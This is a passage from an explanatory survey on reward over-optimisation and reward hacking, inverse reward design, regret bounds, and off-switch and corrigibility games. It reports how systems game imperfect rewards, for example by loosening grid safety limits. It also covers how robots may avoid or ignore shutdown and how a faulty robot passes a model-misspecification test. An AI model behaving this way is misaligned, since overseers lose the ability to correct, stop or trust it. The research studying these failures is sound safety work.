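Gao and colleagues explain the decline by separating two kinds of error. The first is random noise. If noise varies as much as true quality and both follow a bell curve, answers that score 4 points above the mean are only 2 points better than the mean on average. Higher scores still mean better answers, so noise can't explain the decline. The second kind of error appears when answers become unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in the data, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers long after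 the extra words have stopped helping. They think this second error causes most of the decline.

The main limitation is that the researchers built the gold model, which supplied the "true" score, in much the same way as the models they were testing. The experiment also leaves out errors in human judgement, such as preferring an answer that only looks correct. Real over-optimisation could therefore be worse than their curves suggest.

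### What later experiments have found

Training a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula used for reinforcement learning also described how often the chatbot's answers won comparisons judged by GPT-4. Getting a high score without doing what the designer wanted is usually called "reward hacking". *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which continuing to optimise an imperfect reward must eventually make the results worse.

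The problem also affects robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. When the system compared more candidate movements, it increasingly chose ones whose predicted scores were too high. Larger models may reduce reward hacking, but there is no sign that size alone removes it. The lowest rate of reward hacking in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) was 11.9%, for a 32-billion-parameter model with an improved reward.

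Gui and colleagues provide the best evidence about how common the decline is in ordinary use. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Each model chose among up to 32 answers to a question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the answers in the top eighth by score were at least as likely to be correct as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in programming. Eurus-RM-7B did best when choosing between two answers and was 5.9 percentage points less accurate when choosing among 32. Three other models made the results worse even when choosing between only two answers.

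Those results are reassuring about small searches but can't rule out a flaw that only a larger search would find. They also give no reason to dismiss ordinary accuracy tests, because how well a reward model ranked typical answers predicted these failures about as well as a measure of its reliability on the top-ranked answers. There were too few failures to compare the two precisely.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They assume that answers' true rewards are independent and follow a bell curve, and prove that the average gain can't exceed

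$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ is the divergence from the original chatbot, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given request. Moving further from the original chatbot stops helping once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify better answers.

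They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score each reward model could reach grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, which increases by only 40% over that range. For the smallest reward model, $\ln M$ fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain. The slow growth is much clearer, so collecting more of the same comparisons is an inefficient way to make heavy optimisation safe.

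### Heavy-tailed errors and the limits of a penalty

Developers usually try to prevent over-optimisation by penalising the chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour. Instead of maximising the score $U$ alone, they maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[U]-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that the reward model will be accurate on answers similar to the original ones. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the penalty had about the same effect as stopping the optimisation earlier, although they warn that other settings might give a different result.

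In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error larger than $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose a chatbot occasionally gives an answer whose huge score is entirely due to error, and this raises its average score by at least 10 points. The probability that an answer from the original chatbot has an error above $x$ is $e^{-x}$ in the light-tailed case below and $1/x^3$ in the heavy-tailed case.

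| Score of the mistaken answers | How often the chatbot gives one | Divergence, light tail | Divergence, heavy tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 9.9 | 0.15 |
| Above 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10.0 | 0.002 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10.0 | 0.0003 |

The chatbot has to move a long way from its original behaviour to gain those 10 points if the tail is light. If the tail is heavy, an answer that scores a million needs to appear only once in 100,000 answers to raise the average by the same amount, so the chatbot's behaviour hardly changes and the penalty is close to zero. The average score can rise without limit this way, but the answers become no more useful.

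"Catastrophic" here means only that optimisation brings no real benefit. Whether it does harm depends on what the mistaken answers are. If they resemble the plan that closes the hospital, even one in 100,000 could be too many.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty improves the answers without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit. But independence is a strong assumption. If a reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large errors on mediocre ones, the highest scores will go mostly to mediocre answers, even if the errors follow a bell curve.

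Gui and colleagues show what different errors do to best-of-n when true quality has an upper limit:

| Errors | Result as $n$ grows |
| --- | --- |
| Bell curve, independent of quality | Approaches the best possible answer |
| Exponential tail, independent of quality | Levels off above the average |
| Heavy tail, independent of quality | Returns to the average |
| Bell curve, largest for the worst answers | Ends up worse than choosing at random |

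In one of the simulations, a reward model that ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly still failed in this way, so a fairly accurate model isn't necessarily safe to optimise.

Heavy tails are less clearly a problem for existing reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by 0.026, a very small gain for a divergence of 13.35. But they could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts. They suspect that Gao and colleagues saw a decline because the errors depended on true quality, and they warn that rewards based on heavy-tailed quantities, such as financial returns, could behave differently.

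Best-of-n is less exposed to very rare answers than a penalty is, because it can make any answer at most $n$ times as likely. If an answer has a one-in-a-billion chance, choosing the best of 100 raises that to at most one in 10 million. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the problem for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

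### When optimising an imperfect reward helps

An imperfect reward can still improve a system's choices considerably. In the traffic example, using such a reward to choose among nine plans, instead of taking one at random, raised the average true value from 4.9 to 8.1. In PRISM-X, training a chatbot on people's comparisons also raised their ratings of it, although the comparisons predicted individual choices poorly.

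Optimising an inferred reward can help at first, partly because a system usually starts with some options that are bad under almost any reward. A navigation system with the wrong weights for Ben's time and tolls will still improve his trips by removing routes that circle the block or go through the same toll twice. The wrong weights matter only when it has to choose between a fast road with a toll and a slow one without. Aouad and colleagues describe work by Karwowski and others that gives a similar geometric explanation of over-optimisation, in which the inferred and true rewards can agree on the early improvements but disagree once the system reaches the limits of what is possible.

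The distribution of true values matters too. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that optimisation tends to remain useful when true values have a heavier tail than the errors. If a few research projects are thousands of times more valuable than the rest, and a model's errors are never that large, a project with a very high score is probably very good.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to explain why limited optimisation can help and extreme optimisation can be disastrous. They consider a system with a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes, such as a program that manages a power grid and gets a higher reward for fewer outages. Many outages are protective shutdowns, so a capable system could raise its reward by loosening the safety limits that trigger them. A random program would be useless but unlikely to find this strategy.

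They prove that, under their assumptions, a safe reward has to contain at least this many bits of information about what people want:

$$\frac{1}{p}\times D$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome, taken for the outcome where that chance is highest. $D$ measures how far the required performance exceeds what a system would achieve by optimising an unrelated reward. The factor $1/p$ arises because most safe outcomes are impossible in any given situation, so the reward must identify many alternatives. If $p$ is one in a million and $D$ is 2.3 bits, the reward needs at least 2.3 million bits, while one comparison between two options supplies at most one bit.

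The weakest assumption is that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. People's preferences have far more structure than that. Someone who objects to one blackout, for example, will probably object to others. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which all outcomes in a group have the same value, and argue that the number can remain enormous. But learning one group's value still reveals nothing about the other groups, so the theorem is better evidence that a danger exists than of how much information a real system would need.

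Their argument for limited optimisation is also narrow. They prove that, however little information is available, some reward and some level of optimisation do better than the starting point, as long as the starting options differ in value. This doesn't establish that a particular reward learned from people will help, or where a developer should stop optimising. In the traffic example, finding the peak at nine plans required knowing the true value of the bad plan, which the inferred reward had got wrong.

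## Ways to limit the damage from a wrong model

A developer who can't verify an inferred reward can still limit the harm from getting it wrong. The system can plan for several possible rewards at once, calculate how much performance it might lose if the reward is wrong, become more cautious when people act in ways its model didn't predict, or let people overrule it. Researchers have tested all of these methods, mostly in simulations, and each depends on assumptions that can fail.

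### Planning for several possible rewards

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts with a reward that a designer wrote by hand. The fictional designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps that contain only dirt, grass and the target. Later the robot comes across lava, which Alice never thought about. Her reward therefore gives lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that optimizes the reward as written may drive into it.

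Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants, not as a complete statement of it. The method needs the reward she wrote, the maps she had in mind, and a prior over the rewards she might really want. It then applies Boltzmann rationality to Alice herself:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*)\propto e^{\,\beta\, w^*\cdot\tilde\phi}$$

Here $\tilde w$ are the weights she wrote and $w^*$ are the weights she really wants. $\tilde\phi$ lists the average feature counts of a robot that follows $\tilde w$ on her test maps. Under the formula, Alice is likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she would like on those maps. The robot can therefore learn something from her choice about how much she dislikes grass, but its uncertainty about lava stays as wide as in the prior because no test map contained lava.

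A robot that is uncertain about the reward can still take a dangerous route if it maximises its average reward. Suppose it can reach its target in 4 steps by crossing one cell of lava or in 10 steps by going round, and it loses 1 point per step. If the lava is equally likely to be worth −20 or +20 points, its average value is zero, so the robot takes the short cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst-case score over a sample of possible rewards. The short cut's worst case is −24 and the detour's is −10, so the robot goes round. If the sample includes the true reward, the chosen route will do at least as well as its worst-case score.

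The researchers tested this on maps where 5% of the cells were lava. The robot reliably avoided the lava in simple versions. In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers describing each cell instead of a terrain label. It still avoided lava when Alice's reward was a weighted sum of those numbers. It did worse when her reward used a classifier trained on dirt, grass and the target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

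Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, and the choice can change the answer. Suppose there are two routes and two possible rewards:

| | Reward A | Reward B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Route 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Route 2 | 5 | 5 |

If rewards are measured from zero, the worst cases are 4 for route 1 and 5 for route 2, so the robot takes route 2. If they are measured as gains over route 1, the worst cases are 0 and −5, so it takes route 1. We can't tell from behaviour which measure is right, because adding the same number to the value of every option under one reward function doesn't change any choices. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got their best results by comparing each route with average behaviour on the test maps, but they expect the best reference point to depend on the situation.

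A cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, so it would go round a pot of gold it had never seen before just as it goes round lava. In the traffic example from the previous section, this method could reject the plan that closes the hospital entrance, but it might also reject any helpful new plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that it will be important to ask the designer about unfamiliar cases. The method also assumes that a designer's mistakes are random, and it works only if the prior includes something close to the true reward.

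### Calculating how much the system could lose

In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) ask how large a policy's regret could be when nobody knows the true reward. They give the example of a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. If its possible regret is too large, it should ask for more demonstrations before lifting anyone.

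The method needs a model of the environment, some demonstrations, the policy to be judged and a value of $\beta$ for the demonstrator. The researcher uses Bayesian IRL to sample many rewards that could explain the demonstrations, calculates the policy's regret under each one, and sorts the regrets from smallest to largest. With 1,000 sampled rewards, the 950th value estimates a level that regret will stay below with 95% probability. Brown and Niekum use the slightly higher 961st value to allow for chance in the sampling. They also fix the total size of the reward weights, since doubling every weight would double the regret without changing behaviour.

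They tested the method on 200 random grids and compared it with an older bound, which Umar Syed and Robert Schapire published in 2008:

| Demonstrations | New bound on regret | Older bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |

The true regret was below the new bound in 98% of cases. The older bound was never wrong, but with so few demonstrations it was 47.53, which is useless because no policy on these grids could lose more than 10 points. The older method would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach the bound that the new one reached with one.

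In a driving simulation, Brown and Niekum used one demonstration of safe driving to compare three policies. Their baseline was a simpler bound based only on how much each policy's feature totals differ from the demonstrator's.

| Policy | Collisions | Bound on regret | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
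| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The baseline rated the safe driver worst because that driver spent more time in the right lane than the demonstrator did. The new bound ranked all three correctly because the demonstrator's choices, such as changing lanes to avoid a car, make rewards that ignore collisions unlikely.

The bound depends heavily on $\beta$. When the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time and Brown and Niekum set $\beta$ to 50, the method treated errors as preferences and often underestimated the regret. Values between about 1 and 10 worked well. The researchers knew how noisy the demonstrator was because they had built it, and they left choosing $\beta$ for a real person to later work.

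*Conformal prediction* can guarantee how often a range around a prediction will contain a person's rating, even if the model's choice rule is wrong. Suppose a researcher sets aside 99 chatbot answers that people have rated and measures how far the model's prediction was from each rating. If the 90th smallest error is 1.5 points, a range of 1.5 points either side of a new prediction will contain the person's rating at least 90% of the time, as long as the new answers come from the same source as the old ones.

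Researchers have begun to apply conformal prediction to preference models. *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026) uses it to estimate how uncertain each answer is, then weights the training data accordingly. For chatbots trained directly on comparisons, *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) combines it with pessimism, which means acting on a cautious estimate of the reward. The guarantee is attractive, but it applies only to answers like the ones set aside for calibration, and a chatbot that optimises a reward soon produces different ones. Even when a 90% guarantee holds, all the failures could be among the few answers that matter most. The range also covers what people will say, which may differ from what they want.

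### Becoming less confident after a surprise

A system that predicts people's movements can check its predictions every fraction of a second. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, used this to help a small drone fly around a walking person. The drone starts with a model in which the person walks straight to a known goal, with Boltzmann noise set by a parameter $\beta$. Fisac and colleagues take a low $\beta$ to mean that the model is missing something, whereas researchers usually take it to mean that the person is making mistakes.

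Suppose the person can step straight ahead or turn aside, which makes the walk half a metre longer. If $\beta$ is 10 per metre, turning aside has a probability of 0.7%. If $\beta$ is 0.05, it has a probability of 49%. The drone begins by giving the higher value a 95% chance of being right, then updates after each step:

| The person has | Chance that $\beta$ is 10 | Predicted chance of a straight step next |
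| --- | --- | --- |
| Not moved yet | 95% | 97% |
| Turned aside once | 20% | 61% |
| Turned aside twice | 0.3% | 51% |

Two surprising steps are enough to turn a confident prediction into little more than a guess. With this simple update, the higher value would take nine straight steps to become more likely again. The researchers' version recovers faster because it gives older steps less weight.

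The drone then rejects any planned position where it has more than a 1% chance of hitting the person, after leaving room for the largest error it could make in following its path. This limits the risk at each moment if the predictions are right and disturbances such as wind stay within assumed limits. The risk over a whole flight can be higher, since ten moments with separate risks of 1% would add up to nearly 10%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation is optimistic, but point out that the risks at nearby moments overlap and that the drone keeps revising its plan.

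They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated drone. They compared a drone using their method with one that kept $\beta$ at 0.05 and another that kept it at 10.

| Situation | Safety of the adaptive drone | Speed of the adaptive drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person walks straight to a known goal | About the same | About the same |
| Person avoids a coffee spill the drone doesn't know about | Kept further away | Faster |
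| Person heads for an unknown goal | About the same | Several seconds faster |

These results are encouraging, especially since the drone usually didn't have to trade speed for safety. But the two fixed values were extremes, and a sensible value between them might have done nearly as well. The people in the recordings also couldn't react to the drone. The researchers did fly a real drone around a person, and *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated a similar system with two robots and two people. Neither demonstration was large enough to measure how often such a system would fail.

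The later paper *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) also updates $\beta$ after each observed action. It lets the designer choose the lowest value $\beta$ can take, according to how wide a range of movements the robot should guard against.

The main weakness is that the robot becomes careful only after the person does something surprising. If someone steps off a kerb without warning, the robot has no earlier evidence to act on. Lowering $\beta$ also spreads probability only over the actions in the model. Fisac and colleagues assumed that people either walk at about one metre per second or stand still, so someone who broke into a run could move outside even the widest predicted area until the drone had measured the new speed.

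### Asking before acting

A system can also get information from the people it is meant to help. Cooperative IRL, the game described in the introduction, is one way to formalize this. A person and a robot share a reward that only the person knows at the start. The robot has a prior over possible rewards, which the person also knows. The robot learns from what the person does, and the person can choose actions that teach it.

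Ordinary IRL assumes that the person ignores the robot and does the task well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is not generally the best way to teach the robot. In one of their examples, a person who values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51 makes two items, and a robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If the person ignored the robot, they would make two staples. A robot that initially treated all preferences as equally likely would then infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, and the robot interprets this as near-indifference, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own two items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

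*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) objects that people usually can't teach this well because they aren't fully aware of their own preferences. Computing good strategies is also hard, although researchers have made progress. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), the AssistanceZero system gave useful help in Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals.

The best-known use of cooperative IRL is a simple model of whether a robot will let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that has a plan and can carry it out immediately, propose it and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person can approve the plan or press the off switch.

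Suppose an assistant is considering selling Ben's car and buying him a train pass. It estimates an 80% chance that this would leave him 10 points better off and a 20% chance that it would leave him 20 points worse off. Acting immediately is worth $0.8\times10-0.2\times20=4$ points on average. If Ben always judges the plan correctly, waiting for his decision is worth 8 points on average, because he approves the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The assistant therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch, even though it thinks the plan is probably good.

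The reason weakens as the assistant becomes more certain or Ben becomes less reliable:

| Assistant's confidence in the plan | Act immediately | Wait, Ben always right | Wait, Ben right 90% of the time | Wait, Ben right 60% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 |

At 80% confidence, waiting is better as long as Ben is right more than two thirds of the time. At 99%, he has to be right more than 98% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for an assistant whose beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the person follows the Boltzmann rule, the advantage of waiting is

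$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\beta\;\mathbb{E}[\pi(1-\pi)]-|\mu|\,P(\text{correction})$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the person approves the plan, and a correction is any decision that goes against the assistant's best guess. The first part is the value of what the person knows, which is zero if the assistant is certain ($\sigma=0$) or the person chooses at random ($\beta=0$). The second part is the loss that corrections would cause if they were unrelated to the plan's value.

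Making the assistant extremely uncertain doesn't solve the problem. It would defer more but help less, because it couldn't tell which plans were worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grew when the assistant had more plans to choose from. They also note that if the assistant can get the information it would gain by deferring from another source, it may have a reason to disable its off switch, learn more and then decide.

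The result also assumes that Ben knows everything relevant that the assistant knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that without this assumption, an assistant working for a perfectly rational person will sometimes avoid shutdown. Suppose the assistant is sometimes sure that a plan is good and sometimes unsure, and Ben can't tell which. If it always waited for his decision, he would sometimes stop a plan it knew was good, so the two do better if it acts without waiting whenever it is sure. This is sensible if its certainty is justified, but a wrong model can make it sure of a bad plan, which Ben then has no chance to stop.

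### A wrong model can remove the reason to defer

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) argues that a robot shouldn't always obey, because people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own interests. A robot that infers a person's preferences from their orders and acts on those preferences can do better than one that obeys every order, unless the person is perfectly rational. But this assumes the robot has the right model.

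In simulations, a robot whose model left out features that people cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. A robot whose model had irrelevant extra features was more obedient than necessary but still did better than a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. A wrong $\beta$ did no harm when the robot used the single best-fitting reward, since changing $\beta$ only rescales that reward. It could change the decisions of a robot that averaged over all possible rewards.

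They also designed a test for missing features. Suppose a robot's model of Ben includes only driving time and tolls, and he has three possible roads. One takes 20 minutes and has one toll, the next takes 30 minutes and has two, and the last takes 40 minutes and has three. No weights on time and tolls can make the middle road his single best choice. If he orders the robot to take it, he has either made a mistake or cares about something else, such as passing a bakery. In the test, the robot obeys a number of orders and counts how many its model could explain with some set of weights. If the model can explain too few, the robot keeps obeying. With ten trial orders, the test improved results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when none were.

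*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error could make the whole approach fail. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky action worth 2 points if a number $\theta$ is 0, but −50 if $\theta$ is 1. The two values of $\theta$ are equally likely, and the person knows which is correct but the robot doesn't. In one robot in ten, a mistake has reversed a sign, so the robot calculates 54 points instead of −50.

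The faulty robot is uncertain about $\theta$, as it should be according to the theory of the off-switch game. But the risky action looks better to it whatever $\theta$ is, worth 2 points or 54. An order to shut down gives it information only about $\theta$, so nothing the person does can change its decision, and it ignores the order and continues. This loses 50 points in 5% of games, or 2.5 points per game on average, which is more than the other games can make up.

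If the programmers instead force the robot to obey shutdown orders, the person can ask for the safe action and shut down any robot that refuses. This raises the average result to 0.9 points. But a faulty robot may find a way to avoid situations where the person can give that order. Offering a large reward for shutting down makes the working robots shut down too. Making the robot indifferent to shutdown fails if avoiding the shutdown button brings even a small benefit.

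Carey chose these numbers to make the point, so they show that deference can fail but not how often it would. The argument is still convincing, because people most need an off switch when something else has gone wrong, and a switch that works only when the robot's prior and reward function are correct is least reliable in those cases.

### Errors that every candidate shares

All of these methods except conformal prediction calculate uncertainty within a family of models a researcher has chosen. If every model in the family contains the same error, the calculated uncertainty can shrink almost to zero even though the answer is wrong.

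The pessimistic Ben described earlier, for example, cares only about time, and the motorway has no toll, but he believes that it averages 36 minutes instead of 26. With $\beta$ at 0.37 per minute, he takes the 30-minute back streets nine times out of ten. A researcher who assumes that Ben knows the real travel times will infer that he dislikes the motorway as much as 10 extra minutes of driving. The 95% range for this dislike is about 8 to 12 minutes after 100 mornings and 9.8 to 10.2 after 10,000, although the true figure is zero.

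| Method | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Cautious planning | Every likely reward favours the back streets, so the system keeps Ben there |
| Bound on regret | The bound for always taking the back streets is zero, but Ben loses 4 minutes a day |
| Lowering $\beta$ after surprises | Ben behaves as predicted, so $\beta$ stays the same |
| Asking Ben | He chooses the back streets, because he thinks they are faster |

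The error would show up if someone told Ben the real travel times and he believed them. He would then take the motorway on 81% of mornings, while the researcher's model would still predict 10%. But the researcher would have to suspect that Ben is misinformed before trying this.

Some researchers have tried to make robots notice when no model in the family fits. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extends the use of $\beta$ as a measure of confidence to a robot arm that learns from people's demonstrations and pushes. If none of its candidate rewards explains a person's input well, the robot should lower its confidence and treat all the candidates as about equally likely, instead of settling on the least bad one. This is sensible when a missing feature makes people's behaviour look strange, but it would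 not detect Ben's pessimism, because the wrong reward predicts his behaviour perfectly.

Carey gives a more extreme example, aimed at the test that Milli and colleagues proposed. A robot's software treats two different actions as the same one. The person always performs the better version, but the robot performs the worse version whenever it chooses that action. The robot therefore records that it has predicted the person perfectly and passes the test, even though it does the wrong thing every time.

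*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes influencing how people answer so that they fit the model the developer already uses, instead of looking for a better model of their answers. This could reduce errors in comparisons collected for training, but it can't change behaviour already recorded. People who follow a rule more consistently may also still be misinformed about what they are judging.

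Designers can also add safeguards that don't rely on the inferred reward. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that can override the rest of the system. The system must also have no reason to remove the module, and Carey leaves open how to achieve that. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes several separate rewards in a strict order of priority, so that no gain on the task can outweigh a rule against interfering with shutdown. This would help with Carey's faulty robot if the error was in the task reward and not in the safety rules. It would not help Ben, who doesn't know that the system is wasting his time and so has no reason to switch it off.
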